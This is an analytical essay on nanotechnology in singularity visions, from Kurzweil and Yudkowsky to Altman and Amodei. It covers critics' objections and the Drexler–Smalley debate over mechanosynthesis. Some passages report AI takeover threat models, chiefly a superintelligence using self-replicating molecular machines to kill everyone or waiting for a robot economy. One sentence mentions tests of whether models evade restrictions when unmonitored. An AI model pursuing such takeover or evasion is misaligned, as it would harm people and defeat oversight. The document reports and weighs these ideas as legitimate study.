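In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (1999) called nanotechnology the technology most likely to wipe out the human race, and wanted to build a self-improving AI before anyone could fight a war with nanotechnology. His target was 2010, though he would have preferred 2005. He saw AI as protection against nanotechnology then, but he now fears AI more and sees nanotechnology as something a hostile AI might use.

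### Genetics, nanotechnology and robotics

Kurzweil gave these ideas their largest audience and attached dates to them. His 2005 book describes three overlapping revolutions. The first, in genetics, repairs the body by reprogramming its biology. The second, in nanotechnology, goes further and replaces biological parts with stronger and faster ones. The third is in robotics, by which he mainly means AI at or above human level.

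In *Reinventing humanity*, Kurzweil argued that each wave of technology would solve problems left by earlier ones and bring new dangers. He expected society to feel the full effects of the genetic revolution by 2020. *The Drexler-Smalley debate on molecular assembly* (Kurzweil, 2003) predicted full-scale nanotechnology in the 2020s, with tabletop machines making products for pennies a pound. Kurzweil expected human-level AI to follow by 2029 and the singularity in 2045. His earlier book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) predicted that by 2049 swarms of nanobots would project people and objects that feel solid into real rooms.

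These dates come from what Kurzweil calls the law of accelerating returns. He holds that the power and price-performance of information technology double about every year, and that the overall pace of innovation doubles every decade. He based his nanotechnology forecast on the size of machines' smallest features, which were shrinking by a factor of four in each dimension per decade. At that rate, most electronic parts and many mechanical ones would be under 100 nanometres across by the 2020s. This is a much better forecast for chips than for assemblers. Chip factories deposit and etch whole layers of material, and doing that on a smaller scale does not show how to put a reactive molecule in a chosen place.

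In *Reinventing Humanity*, Kurzweil (2006) promised almost any physical product on demand, an end to hunger and poverty, and lives as long as people choose. He cited an estimate by Freitas that removing half of all medically preventable conditions would raise life expectancy to about 150 years. The estimate makes sense only if ageing is among the conditions removed.

In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil expects nanorobots in the brain as well as in the body and the environment. Yudkowsky's early essays do not emphasise this use in the brain. Billions of nanorobots would sit in the brain's capillaries and communicate with its neurons, first to create virtual reality and later to add to a person's thinking. The biological part of the mind would stay as it is while the artificial part doubled every year. If the artificial part began at a thousandth of the brain's capacity, it would catch up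 in ten years and be a thousand times larger ten years after that.

This helps explain why Kurzweil worries less than Yudkowsky. Kurzweil expects superintelligence to grow largely out of people, and he insists that future machines will be human even when they are not biological. Anyone who doubts that nanobots can work inside a living brain has less reason to be calm, because superintelligence could then arrive without people merging with machines.

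Kurzweil's foglets can do more than Hall's. In the 2005 book they manipulate light and sound, so that real surroundings can change shape as freely as virtual ones, without the goggles that Hall's version needs. In one of the book's imaginary conversations, a woman from 2004 asks whether she will have to live in virtual reality. Kurzweil tells her that it will be "foglet reality" and explains the term.

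Nineteen years later, in *The Singularity is Nearer*, Kurzweil kept 2029 as the date for human-level AI. He now expects nanobots to connect brains to computers in the 2030s.

### Reward, hands and stakes

Nanotechnology has three roles in these stories. The most familiar is to provide the free goods and endless health that people hope for. A superintelligence that could only think would produce theorems, advice and novels, so these hopes also require a machine that turns its ideas into objects. Drexler and Freitas had already described what such a machine might make and what its products might cost.

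Nanotechnology would also let the AI act on the physical world without human help. An AI in a data centre can send messages, but to change anything physical it needs people, or machines that people have built, and it has to wait for suppliers, lorries and construction crews. With molecular manufacturing, it could turn common materials into whatever it designed, starting with more machines. The ability to make the medicines it designs would therefore also end its dependence on people.

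Nanotechnology's third role in the singularity view is to make the stakes look unlimited. Mines, factories and workers limit what even a brilliant AI could do with today's industry. If machines can build from any common atoms, most of the solar system becomes raw material. Kurzweil points out that all life on Earth accounts for less than a millionth of the solar system's matter and energy. He means this to reassure us, since machines would lose little by leaving us alone, but the same comparison makes the gain look vast to whoever gets the machines first. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, from the research group Forethought, anticipates enough abundance to give everyone a life that today's billionaires would envy, but it also lists nanotechnology among the dangers, along with bioweapons and drone swarms.

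Arguments that AI could kill everyone also use nanotechnology to explain how the AI would act on the physical world. One natural objection is that an AI that destroyed humanity would lose the people who run its power stations and make its chips. Yudkowsky has long answered with a scenario in which a superintelligence obtains molecular machines that build copies of themselves from common materials. With these it could run its own industry and kill everyone, possibly before anyone knew there was a conflict.

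Yudkowsky and Soares say that their book's case for the danger does not depend on such machines being possible. In the takeover scenario they chose, the AI has no general ability to build with atomic precision, and they argue that humanity would lose to a superintelligence anyway. An AI could instead wait until the economy was full of robots that could maintain its hardware.

The reply answers anyone who treats nanotechnology as the only route to catastrophe, but it leaves open how quickly one would happen. Robots need mines, factories and years of construction, most of it in plain view, which would give people some chance to notice and respond. Anyone who expects disaster within days and without warning still has to assume molecular machines or something about as powerful.

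### A solved world

Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher, posted on the Extropians' mailing list in the 1990s. In *Deep Utopia* (2024), he assumes that superintelligence has gone well and that civilisation has reached "technological maturity", with nearly every capability that physics allows. His examples include atomically precise manufacturing and the reversal of ageing. He then asks what would be left for people to do.

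Bostrom calls the loss of paid work shallow redundancy. This is the easier part of the problem, because people could fill their time with hobbies. In deep redundancy, the hobbies become pointless too. Someone who goes to the gym to stay fit could get the same body from a treatment. People who enjoy choosing furniture could let a machine choose, and it would predict their taste better than they could. A robot might even do some of the work of raising children better than a parent.

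Bostrom thinks that much would survive. People could still have pleasure and rich experiences, and do things for their own sake. They could also take on artificial purposes, as players do in a game. A golfer who sends a robot to drop the ball in the hole has not played golf. Traditions and relationships could supply further reasons to act, since a friend may want you, rather than a machine, to do something.

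In *Singularity Fun Theory*, Yudkowsky had also worried about whether immortal people would have to edit their own minds to avoid boredom. His example came from Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City*, in which a man could happily carve table legs for a thousand years. At Bostrom's technological maturity, anyone could get rid of boredom this way. It would be harder to decide whether a life spent happily carving table legs was a good one.

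Bostrom's argument barely depends on nanotechnology, which serves only as a reward, because any technology that left people with nothing useful to do would raise the same questions. His book is therefore not evidence that the machines will be built, and he does not present it as a forecast.

### Robots take over from the fog

By 2025 the heads of the largest AI companies were making similarly large promises. In his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, expects intelligence and energy to become "wildly abundant" in the 2030s. He uses Vinge's term "singularity" with little of Vinge's alarm, and says people will still love their families and swim in lakes. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Sam Altman envisions the gentle singularity* (2025) quotes his nearer predictions, that AI systems will likely produce novel insights in 2026 and that robots may do real-world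 tasks in 2027.

Altman keeps Drexler's idea of machines that make machines, but at human size. Faster, Please!'s *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public* discusses a passage in which he supposes that people build the first million humanoid robots "the old-fashioned way" and that the robots then run the whole supply chain, from the mines to the factories that make more robots. Thirteen doublings would turn a million robots into about eight billion, or one for each person alive. This would take 13 years if each doubling took a year, but less than four hours for the assemblers Drexler described in 1986.

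Elon Musk expects the same from humanoid robots. At Tesla's shareholder meeting in November 2025, he presented the Optimus robot as the way to end poverty. Later that month, he told an investment forum that work would be optional within 10 to 20 years and that money would eventually stop mattering. He recommended Iain Banks's Culture novels as a picture of such a world. In the novels, benevolent superintelligent machines run a society without scarcity.

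Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, told the CBS programme *60 Minutes* in April 2025 that AI might help end all disease within about a decade. He also talks of "radical abundance", the title of Drexler's 2013 book. Drexler expected the abundance to come from a particular kind of factory, while Hassabis expects it to come from AI that solves scientific problems in general, such as finding new materials and cheaper sources of energy.

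Amodei concentrates on medicine. *Anthropic CEO says AI could cure most major diseases within next decade* (Mion, 2026) reports that he predicted in September 2026 that AI could help cure most diseases in five to ten years. In November, in a video for investors ahead of Anthropic's flotation, he said that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness could be gone in less than ten years. *Can AI cure cancer?* (Constantin, 2026) reports that doctors, including the former German health minister Karl Lauterbach, called the timeline impossible. People selling shares have a reason to sound hopeful, and Amodei was less definite in another video, saying it might take five, ten or fifteen years.

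He had earlier spoken of fitting the medical progress of the whole 21st century into five to ten years, and even of doubling the human lifespan, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO阿莫代伊预言：癌症、心脏病等重大疾病或在10年内成为历史* (2026). The report gives a tenfold speed-up, which would fit a century's progress into ten years. Fitting it into five would take a twentyfold speed-up.

Much of the Extropian programme survives in these promises. AI still does the research, machines still build machines, and poverty and disease still end. Longer life survives too, though the companies' leaders talk much more about curing diseases than about living for ever. Uploading has mostly disappeared. Amodei left it out of his essay "Machines of Loving Grace" because he thought science-fiction trappings put readers off. Part of the change may be in vocabulary, since Torres (2026), in *Dario Amodei’s “Age of Miracles” Is a Death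 Trap*, likens Amodei's "biological freedom" to the Extropians' "morphological freedom" to remake the body.

Altman's and Musk's versions replace the assembler, the nanofactory and the fog with humanoid robots that do physical work for the AI. The robots can use existing tools, doors and lorries, and companies can build them without mechanosynthesis. This makes the new promises easier to believe than the old ones, but the promised goods would be less cheap. Robots could remove nearly all the labour cost of a chair and of the factory that makes it, though they would still have to mine, grow and transport the materials. The finished chair also could not turn into a table, as one made of utility fog could.

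## The critics' case that imagination has replaced analysis

Altman and Musk repeated the old promise of abundance but replaced the assembler with a humanoid robot. Several critics see a pattern in such changes, in which the promised outcome stays the same while the technology meant to deliver it changes to whatever looks promising at the time. These critics mostly leave the chemistry to others. They ask how people got from "physics allows this" to "this is coming", an objection that would matter even if every calculation in *Nanosystems* were right.

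### "If" and "then"

The best-known version of this criticism comes from the German philosopher of science Nordmann (2007), who described a recurring slip in debates about nanotechnology in *If and Then*. Someone supposes that molecular manufacturing might be achievable within 20 to 50 years and, by the end of the sentence, concludes that society has to prepare for global abundance and reorganise its economy. People then forget the "if" and argue about how to share the abundance without asking whether it will arrive.

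The slip can create moral pressure. If there were a cure for ageing, it would be fair to ask whether withholding it was like murder. In the shortened version, anyone who doubts that researchers will find a cure in time is already an accomplice, however remote the cure is. Nordmann doesn't attribute this version to anyone specific, though he quotes de Grey as seeing no difference between saving a life with medicine and saving it by defeating ageing.

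Nordmann distinguishes physical possibility, or what the laws of nature allow, from technical possibility, or what people can build. Drexler could accept this distinction, since his exploratory engineering deals only with physical possibility. But readers go wrong when they assume that a machine will be built because it could work.

Nordmann cites global warming as a forecast that was examined properly. People asked whether the warming was real, whether it would continue and what might stop it before they worried about the ethics of life in a flooded Netherlands. Measurements of the present and the past can answer much of that, and the forecast did not depend on a scientific breakthrough.

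One of the forecasts Nordmann criticised can now be checked. Participants at a workshop on brain–computer interfaces noted that paralysed patients could send 2 bits a minute in 2002 and 40 bits, or about five letters, a few years later. They suggested that at a similar rate of progress the devices might match natural speech by 2020. Nordmann objected that no existing trend led from spelling out letters to anything like speech. But in 2023 researchers at Stanford reported an implant that let a woman with motor neurone disease produce 62 words a minute, over a third of conversational speed. The progress was real, though slower than the workshop had suggested. Nordmann was still right to distrust the curve, because a twentyfold gain every four years would have reached the speed of speech by about 2013.

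He also calls attention "a scarce resource" in ethics, and worries that ethicists who debate the rights of immortals have less time for toxic nanoparticles or for deep-brain stimulation, which can already change a patient's mood when switched on. The British physicist Richard Jones took up this argument against molecular nanotechnology in *Against nanoethics*, a post on his blog, Soft Machines.

The philosopher Rebecca Roache replied to Nordmann in 2008 that the question of speculation was a distraction. She argued that people should put their effort where it does the most good, which can include preparing for an unlikely event if it would do severe enough harm. She also argued that a rule against speculation would leave scientific progress without ethical guidance.

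People buy fire insurance on much the same reasoning, but insurers know roughly how often houses burn. Suppose a war fought with molecular machines would cost $1 trillion. If the chance of it is one in a thousand, it makes sense to spend up to $1 billion to prevent it, but if the chance is one in a billion, the limit is $1,000. Nobody knows which figure is closer, so the calculation can justify almost any budget. Roache is right that calling a scenario speculative doesn't settle the argument, but anyone who wants public money to prepare for it has to give some idea of how likely it is.

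Much of this disagreement goes away if writers label their speculation. Armin Grunwald, who studies how societies assess new technology, accepts speculation as long as writers make clear what kind of knowledge it rests on. He would call it exploratory philosophy and keep it separate from applied ethics. *Dirty Hands, Speculative Minds, and Smart Machines* defends speculation as a way to draw attention to values and questions that people would otherwise miss. Johnson and Romanis (2023), in *The relationship between speculation and translation in Bioethics*, warn that judging all bioethics by its practical impact could leave too little room for such work.

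Nordmann does not object to visions used as thought experiments. Philosophers learn something from imagining a brain in a vat without expecting one to exist. Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* uses visions in this way. Kurzweil, however, predicts when his visions will come true, so Nordmann's complaint fully applies to him.

### Newton and the iPhone

In *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions* (MIT Technology Review, 2017), the roboticist and iRobot co-founder Rodney Brooks imagines handing an iPhone to Isaac Newton. Newton sees it glow, play church music and display the pages of his own *Principia*. Because he can't work out how it does any of this, he can't tell what it is unable to do. He might expect it to run forever without charging, as a prism does, or to turn lead into gold.

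Brooks thinks that people discussing technology far ahead of their own are in Newton's position. They don't know its limits, so nobody can refute what they claim for it. He kept running into this in arguments about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can handle the full range of tasks a person can. People answered his doubts by saying he didn't understand how powerful AGI would be, which he wrote was "not an argument."

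The criticism that these visions are magic rather than analysis is weak against the designers, because Hall, Freitas and Drexler give sizes, speeds and power figures that anyone can check. Some of Hall's figures fail the check, such as the density of his fog and the heat from its computers, but this shows that his claims can be tested.

The criticism works better against Yudkowsky and Soares's argument that a superintelligence would find *some* design that works. Nobody can examine every possible design, so no number of failures would count decisively against the argument. They may still be right, but critics no longer have a specific design to check, because the claim is now mainly about what an unbuilt mind could invent.

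Critics can still answer a magical claim by calculating limits, which is better than calling the claim unfalsifiable, because some limits apply to every device. As Brooks writes, "Nothing in the universe is without limit." Hall's passenger, for example, would undergo 50 times gravity when stopping from 100 mph in two metres, however clever the design.

Brooks also warns against assuming that rapid growth will continue indefinitely. The storage in a $400 iPod repeatedly doubled, from 10 gigabytes in 2002 to 160 in 2007, and he used to show these figures to sponsors of his laboratory at MIT. Ten more years at about that rate would have given 160,000 gigabytes, but the best iPhone of 2017 had 256. No law of physics prevented more storage, but most people had enough room for their music and photos, so there was little reason to sell them more.

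The astrophysicist Adam Becker attacks a much larger extrapolation in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a chapter of his book *More Everything Forever* that has the same title as Amodei's essay. He quotes Kurzweil's claim that the 21st century will bring roughly 20,000 years of progress instead of 100. The figure seems to come from assuming that each decade brings twice as much progress as the one before. If the 2000s are worth 20 years at the old pace, the 2010s 40, and so on, the ten decades add up to 20,460 years.

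Half of Kurzweil's total comes from the 2090s. If the doubling stopped in mid-century and the pace then held steady, the century's progress would total about 2,200 years, which would still be astonishing but is almost nine-tenths less than he predicts. Nearly all of his figure therefore depends on the decades we know least about today.

Brooks's last warning is that people replace equipment slowly. Factories still run on a type of controller that dates from 1968, and one of its large manufacturers told him that it aimed for three software upgrades every 20 years. Believers in nanofactories can fairly answer that a machine able to copy itself in an hour would not have to wait for people to replace the old ones. But the ordinary pace would still apply until somebody built the first one with ordinary equipment.

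### Everything at once

The web developer Maciej Cegłowski objects instead that the beliefs come as a set. In a talk in Zagreb, published by Idle Words as *Superintelligence* (2016), he argued that anyone who accepts the usual story about superintelligence also ends up believing that it could build tiny machines that would end scarcity. These machines could also scan brains, so people could move into computers and nobody would have to die. Believers then conclude that everyone must colonise the galaxy, for reasons Cegłowski says he has never understood.

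Cegłowski counted four routes to immortality in these beliefs. Medical nanotechnology could keep the body young. A scan could move the mind into a computer, even from a frozen head. An AI could rebuild the dead from records and other people's memories. And if the world is already a simulation, whoever runs it may have kept backups. He called the result "Religion 2.0", with a God that believers build for themselves. People still read the talk, and Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* (2026) summarised it in June.

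MIRI, the institute where Yudkowsky and Soares work, published a point-by-point answer in 2017. On this point, *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* argues that beliefs often cluster because similar principles drive them, but they remain separate. Someone can think AI safety is important and also think molecular nanotechnology will never work.

That is correct, and it creates a problem for the visions as well as for Cegłowski. If the beliefs are separate, each needs its own evidence, and the whole set is less likely than any one part. Suppose somebody thinks superintelligence has an 80 per cent chance of arriving this century. They also give each later step a 50 per cent chance if the one before it happens: superintelligence produces a working nanofactory, the factory leads to robots that are safe in the bloodstream, and those robots stop ageing. The chance of the whole story is then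 10 per cent.

These numbers are invented, and ageing might end without robots. But a reader who finds each step fairly plausible can easily believe the whole story, even though those same judgements imply that it is unlikely.

MIRI also gives a reason why the beliefs cluster, which is that machines that think better should make a large difference to any technology held back mainly by a lack of thinking. Whether this applies to nanofactories depends on how much of the remaining work is thinking and how much is slow experiment. Cegłowski doesn't address this, and he treats nanotechnology as absurd by association without arguing against it.

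He instead defends judging ideas by the people who hold them. He imagines visitors in funny robes who say that a UFO is coming in two years. They have an answer to everything, and after an hour he is convinced. He thinks he should still send them away, because all his experience suggests that they belong to a cult. He adds that he is easily persuaded and used to drive home at night terrified by radio programmes about alien abduction.

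MIRI replies that anyone who bet against the Wright brothers because so many earlier people had wrongly thought they could fly would have lost the bet. Medicine and religion both promise to heal the sick, and we can tell them apart by looking at the arguments and the results. This seems right for readers who can follow the arguments. Someone who knows no chemistry and is reading the 500 pages of *Nanosystems* is in a position more like Cegłowski's and can reasonably be suspicious, though that suspicion doesn't show whether diamond gears would work.

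### The wish and the machine

Jones has physical objections to Drexler's machines, but he also has a theory about why people believe in them. The blog Amor Mundi (2007) quotes him as putting transhumanists' attachment to molecular manufacturing down to "the coupling of group-think and wishful thinking". Transhumanists want to use technology to overcome the limits of the human body and mind. In *Transhumanism*, Jones announced an e-book on the subject, whose subtitle calls technological transcendence a delusion. On his account, Drexler's machines appealed to people because they seemed to offer an escape from ageing and death.

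In Soft Machines' *The enduring appeal of superintelligence, superabundance, and eternal life*, Jones recalls speaking at a Foresight Institute weekend in San Francisco in 2005, where he met Drexler, de Grey, Hall and Merkle. Most people there expected that engineering would soon bring enormous wealth and end disease and old age. The audience included dot-com millionaires, senior military-industrial figures and a few congressmen. They received him politely, but he felt uncomfortable among people whose belief system he did not share.

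Jones describes that weekend in an admiring review of Becker's *More Everything Forever*. Becker calls the outlook "the ideology of technological salvation". Its followers, in Jones's summary, believe that every human problem is really a technological one and that solving it will be hugely profitable. They also hope technology will let them overcome limits such as death. Becker thinks fear of death is a large part of what drives them.

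If believers chose the technology to fit their wish, we would expect them to keep the goal when the technology disappoints them, and the history fits this fairly well. Nordmann noticed in 2007 that nanotechnology had replaced cryonics as the respectable way to talk about immortality. By 2025 AI had largely replaced nanotechnology, as in Hassabis's talk of "radical abundance".

But anyone with a practical goal changes methods when one fails. People who wanted to fly tried flapping wings, balloons and gliders before they tried engines. Some of the histories don't fit Jones's theory either. Hall says that the idea for the fog began with a seat belt, and Drexler's 1981 paper began with proteins. Hall wished to become a cloud of foglets only after he had designed them.

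Jones had a stake in the dispute, since he had long argued for a rival kind of nanotechnology modelled on biology. This doesn't make him wrong, and the same applies to people who want to live for ever. A wish may explain why somebody believes a claim on thin evidence, but it can't show that the claim is false, since people also wished for antibiotics before they were developed.

The transhumanist writer Giulio Prisco accepted part of the charge. In an essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, he asked what was wrong with wishful thinking, since it keeps a swimmer going when the shore is almost out of sight, but he added that the swimmer also has to swim. Prisco (2016), in *Review of ‘Against Transhumanism’ by Richard Jones*, was generous to Jones and highly recommended his earlier book on nanotechnology. Hope may well keep researchers working through bad years, but it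 isn't evidence of how close their goal is or whether they can reach it.

In a 2026 attack on Amodei, Torres makes the more serious charge that promises of medical miracles hide a posthuman aim. Amodei chose to leave mind uploading out of his essay, which shows care about presentation but falls well short of showing a hidden plan. Whether a cancer drug works also doesn't depend on what its maker hopes will come next. Motives matter more when the public has to decide how much power to give these companies, or how far to trust a forecast that no outsider can check.

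Official figures put life expectancy in the United States at 78.4 years in 2023, nearly a year higher than in 2005, but Jones writes in his review that it is lower now than in 2005 and gives its peak as 76.7 years in 2014. His broader point still holds, because the official figures show a gain of less than three weeks a year, and escape velocity needs many months a year.

### "Nanobots will cure ageing after the singularity"

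This sentence fairly summarizes what many enthusiasts expect. A timeline would also need the intermediate steps, a measure of how fast each is progressing, the possible causes of delay, and a result that would show the forecast to be wrong.

The steps would include at least these:

- A machine builds a stiff, three-dimensional part by placing molecules.
- Machines put such parts together into a working motor and a working computer.
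- A factory makes trillions of robots at a price that a hospital can pay.
- The robots run on the blood's own fuel and leave the body without harming it.
- Researchers know which damage causes ageing, and what each kind of tissue should look like without it.
- Treated animals live longer, and then treated people do.

The designers do well on this part of the task. Drexler and Freitas wrote hundreds of pages about what the machines would look like at several of these steps, and the Nanofactory Collaboration published a list of missing capabilities. People who invoke the singularity tend to skip the steps because they expect a superintelligence to complete them so fast that nobody needs to list them.

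Rates are much harder to find. Freitas's artificial red blood cell has 18 billion structural atoms. A laboratory that could add one atom a second without mistakes, which is better than today's instruments can do, would take about 570 years to build one cell. To build one in an hour, it would need faster tools or more of them to place 5 million atoms a second, which is about 22 doublings of the original rate.

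The laboratory would get there around 2071 if the rate doubled every two years, or around 2037 if it doubled every six months. Whether that happens soon or perhaps in our grandchildren's time therefore depends almost entirely on the doubling time, which the visions don't include. Kurzweil's figures for shrinking machine parts measure something else. And this calculation covers only the making of one rather simple robot.

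Testing in people is the most obvious bottleneck, but the delay might be shorter than sceptics assume. About 2 per cent of 70-year-olds die each year. If a treatment halved that risk, a trial with 2,000 treated people and 2,000 untreated ones would have roughly 60 deaths in the treated group and 120 in the untreated group after three years, a gap far too large to be luck. A trial could therefore show quickly that a real cure for ageing worked. But finding out whether it caused cancer in the twentieth year would still take about twenty years, no matter how intelligent its designer was.

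The forecast's most serious flaw is the phrase "after the singularity", because it means no outcome could prove the forecast wrong. If no nanobots appear, an enthusiast can say that the singularity hasn't happened yet, even if AI has become far cleverer than people. A testable version would name an observation and a deadline, such as a laboratory building a moving part by mechanosynthesis within five years of AI outperforming the best human chemists.

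Kurzweil deserves some credit for naming years that people can hold him to. De Grey also named a test, in mice, though he made it conditional on funding. Drexler generally refuses to give dates, which is reasonable too, since he can show that something is possible without saying when it will happen. His readers make a mistake when they take their confidence from his calculations and their dates from Kurzweil's curves, because the calculations don't support those dates and the curves don't show that the machines would work.

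The lack of a timetable for nanofactories is also no evidence that they are far off. In 1901, after a bad season with their gliders, Wilbur Wright told his brother that people would not fly for fifty years, but the brothers flew in 1903. A missing schedule shows only that nobody knows the date, so sceptics who say nanofactories must be centuries away need other evidence.

### Where AI overtook the critics

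Most of these writers criticised ideas about AI as well as nanotechnology, and several of them have turned out to be badly wrong about AI.

Brooks wrote in MIT Technology Review in 2017 that a program which could label a photo "people playing Frisbee in a park" had no chance of answering whether a three-month-old could play. He was right about the programs of that time. He also thought that research on general AI was stuck on the same problems of reasoning and common sense as fifty years earlier, and that machine learning needed special preparation for every new kind of problem. He called the success of deep learning "an isolated event". But that success has continued for nine more years, and by late 2026 a single model based on deep learning can answer all his Frisbee questions, write large programs and prove new theorems.

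His prediction was better when he said that superintelligence would not arrive suddenly, and that the world would first live with a series of lesser machines, some of them "quite annoying".

Cegłowski argued on Idle Words that AI progress came from training fairly simple networks on large amounts of data, which left a machine nothing in itself to improve. He was right about the data, but AI systems now do part of the research used to build their successors. He also called the danger from AI "completely inaccessible to experiment". Researchers now routinely run experiments on it, such as checking whether a model tries to get around its restrictions in tests made to look unmonitored.

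His most memorable argument was that Stephen Hawking, for all his intelligence, couldn't make a cat get into a carrier, so a disembodied AI might be just as helpless. MIRI answered in 2017 that an AI with an internet connection could hire somebody to catch the cat. That sounded like a debating point at the time, but people now routinely let AI agents send messages and place orders for them.

Nordmann's mistake hurts his case more, because it bears on his argument about scarce attention. He cited as an example of credulity a 2006 passage in which Bostrom asked readers to consider that intelligent machines might exist within 50 years. Nordmann objected to discussing the consequences of something that "remains incredible". Less than twenty years later, governments spend a good deal of time on those consequences, and the few people who worked on them in 2007 were not wasting their concern. MIRI's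 argument for starting early looks strong here, since the extra years matter if the problem turns out to be hard and little is lost if it turns out to be easy.

Becker's book is more recent but already looks dated on this subject. According to Soft Machines, Becker insists that language models can't develop into AGI in the older sense, which implied agency and some kind of consciousness. Jones thought this perhaps too dismissive, though his examples of what the models might do were fairly modest, such as disrupting search and advertising and speeding up programming. A program doesn't need to be conscious to design a molecule, and whether the models are conscious is still an open question.

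AI and nanotechnology have had very different histories since the critics wrote, so being badly wrong about AI doesn't mean they are probably wrong about nanofactories too, though it is fair to trust their instincts about the future somewhat less. Jones points out in *The slow road to digital matter*, on Soft Machines, that Kurzweil's 2005 timetable had full molecular nanotechnology arriving around 2025, a few years before superhuman AI. AI has advanced enormously since then, while Drexler's version of nanotechnology remains largely unrealised.

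In 2007 the critics' general complaints applied equally to AI and molecular manufacturing. Both were speculative, had devoted believers who hoped to live for ever, and had no known limits. Nobody could have used those complaints to predict which of the two would succeed. Evidence specific to each technology would have been more useful. AI researchers had tests on which their programs improved from year to year, and later they had customers. Molecular manufacturing still has neither, though there has been early laboratory work on placing a few atoms. The forecast that Nordmann picked out, of molecular manufacturing within 20 to 50 years, covers 2027 to 2057, so it is too early to call it wrong.

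## Can machines build things atom by atom?

Nanofactories, cell repair machines and affordable foglets all depend on mechanosynthesis, in which a machine pushes molecules together so that they bond. If this does not work reliably, none of these devices can exist, however capable AI becomes. Chemists and engineers argued about it for more than twenty years with very few experiments to go on. Since December 2025 a Canadian company has published several experiments that support Drexler on the basic chemistry, but they are extremely slow, and the largest carbon pattern in them has 18 atoms.

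### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

Drexler's most prominent critic was Richard Smalley, a chemist at Rice University who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering fullerenes, hollow cages of carbon. Smalley was enthusiastic about other kinds of nanotechnology and campaigned for a national research programme. He said that *Engines of Creation* had got him started in the field. But in *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots*, published in Scientific American in September 2001, he asked how soon people would see Drexler's robots and replied that "the simple answer is never".

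The electrons in a bond respond to every atom nearby, so a new atom disturbs its neighbours as it arrives. Smalley argued that a robot placing an atom would therefore need an extra arm to control each of those neighbours. The arms are made of atoms too, so they could not all fit in a space only about a nanometre across. Smalley called this the fat fingers problem. His sticky fingers problem was that the atom would bond to the hand carrying it, so the robot often could not release it in the right place.

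Smalley's argument works well against a robot that handles loose atoms, but Drexler's designs move reactive molecules. The atoms in a molecule already hold one another in place, so the machine does not have to grip each one. Drexler made this reply in an open letter to Smalley in 2003, adding that enzymes and ribosomes build molecules precisely without fingers. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) introduced that letter and the three that followed to readers of *Chemical & Engineering News*.

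### The argument about water

Smalley agreed that something like an enzyme could do precise chemistry, but he wrote that enzymes work in water and so cannot make anything that water would destroy. Living things make wood, flesh and bone, but not silicon crystals or steel. A robot with enzymes inside would also need water, nutrients and a way to detect worn-out enzymes. If Drexler meant enzyme-like chemistry without water, Smalley wanted to know what it was, because he thought it had "eluded us for centuries".

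Drexler answered that the factory in *Nanosystems* contains no enzymes and needs no solvent. Its machinery keeps reactive molecules away from everything except their targets, which prevents most side reactions. It can hold two molecules in the best position while they vibrate against each other over a trillion times a second. He expected well-chosen reactions to run about a million times a second and to fail as rarely as a computer's switches.

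Smalley was wrong to claim that water is essential. Alexander Klibanov of MIT showed in 1984 that some enzymes work in organic solvents with almost no water, as Drexler pointed out in a further reply on KurzweilAI's *Drexler vs. Smalley on molecular assembly* (2003). Chip factories also grow layers of silicon from hot gases without enzymes. Foresight Institute's *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology* reprints a June 2004 letter in which Drexler said he had found no scientist willing to endorse Smalley's claim about water.

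Smalley's other objection was better. He accepted that pushing two molecules together would make them react, but he expected the wrong reaction most of the time. The atoms involved can move in many ways, and an arm controls only a few directions. He compared the method to pushing a boy and a girl together to make them fall in love. Drexler had said that if a reaction went wrong, the designer could choose different reactants or a different product. Smalley thought the remaining reactions would make "a very, very short list". Neither man could settle by argument how many reliable reactions chemists can find.

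### Jitter, friction and dirt

Jones, the physicist who runs Soft Machines, accepted from the start that tiny machines are possible, since living cells are full of them, but he doubted that cells support the case for Drexler's kind. *Nanotechnology: radical new science or plus ça change?* (2005) records a debate at the University of Nottingham in which he and Hall both spoke. Jones argued that proteins are floppy and use the constant collisions with water molecules, which change their shape when a muscle contracts. Drexler's parts are stiff and have to resist those collisions.

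Hall replied by pointing to ATP synthase, the enzyme that makes the cell's fuel, which has a recognisable rotor and shaft. Bacteria also have propellers. Since evolution never gave wheels to larger animals such as dogs, Hall thought that rotating parts must suit the molecular scale especially well. Jones admired the same enzyme, which is more than 95 per cent efficient, but attributed that efficiency to its softness. Both descriptions are accurate, and the enzyme shows that a rotating molecular machine can work when it is soft and wet. Whether a hard, dry one could work remains open.

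Jones raised more specific objections in his blog post *Six challenges for molecular nanotechnology*. One is that heat makes every small part jitter. The typical displacement of a part that behaves like a spring of stiffness s is √(kT/s), where T is the absolute temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. For a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre at room temperature, the displacement is about 0.02 nanometres, roughly a tenth of an atom's width.

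The designers had done such calculations long before. In the Foresight Institute's *nanotechnology debate round 1 to merkle over moskovits*, Merkle answers a chemist who raised the same problem by citing two chapters of *Nanosystems*. Jones accepted that the tip of a single arm could be steady enough, but argued that the arm's mountings would wobble too. Ten such parts joined end to end would be a tenth as stiff, and the jitter would grow to about 0.06 nanometres, which is still less than the width of an atom but leaves much less room for error. He wanted simulations of whole machines in which the software did not hold any part still.

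He also doubted that the parts would keep their shape. Atoms at a surface have fewer neighbours than atoms inside and often rearrange, and a gear a few nanometres wide is nearly all surface. Small diamond clusters, for example, can grow a skin like graphite. One of Jones's readers replied that engineers might make use of such skins, though they would first have to be able to predict them.

Hall told the Nottingham audience that a bearing could be well over 99 per cent efficient if its useful motion barely shook the surrounding atoms. He admitted that a bad design would overheat within milliseconds. David Forrest, then president of the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing, cited measurements of extremely low friction between nested carbon tubes. Jones answered that detailed simulations gave more friction than Drexler's estimates wherever the two could be compared. Higher friction would be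 an especially serious problem for the fog because Hall assumed motors that waste almost no energy.

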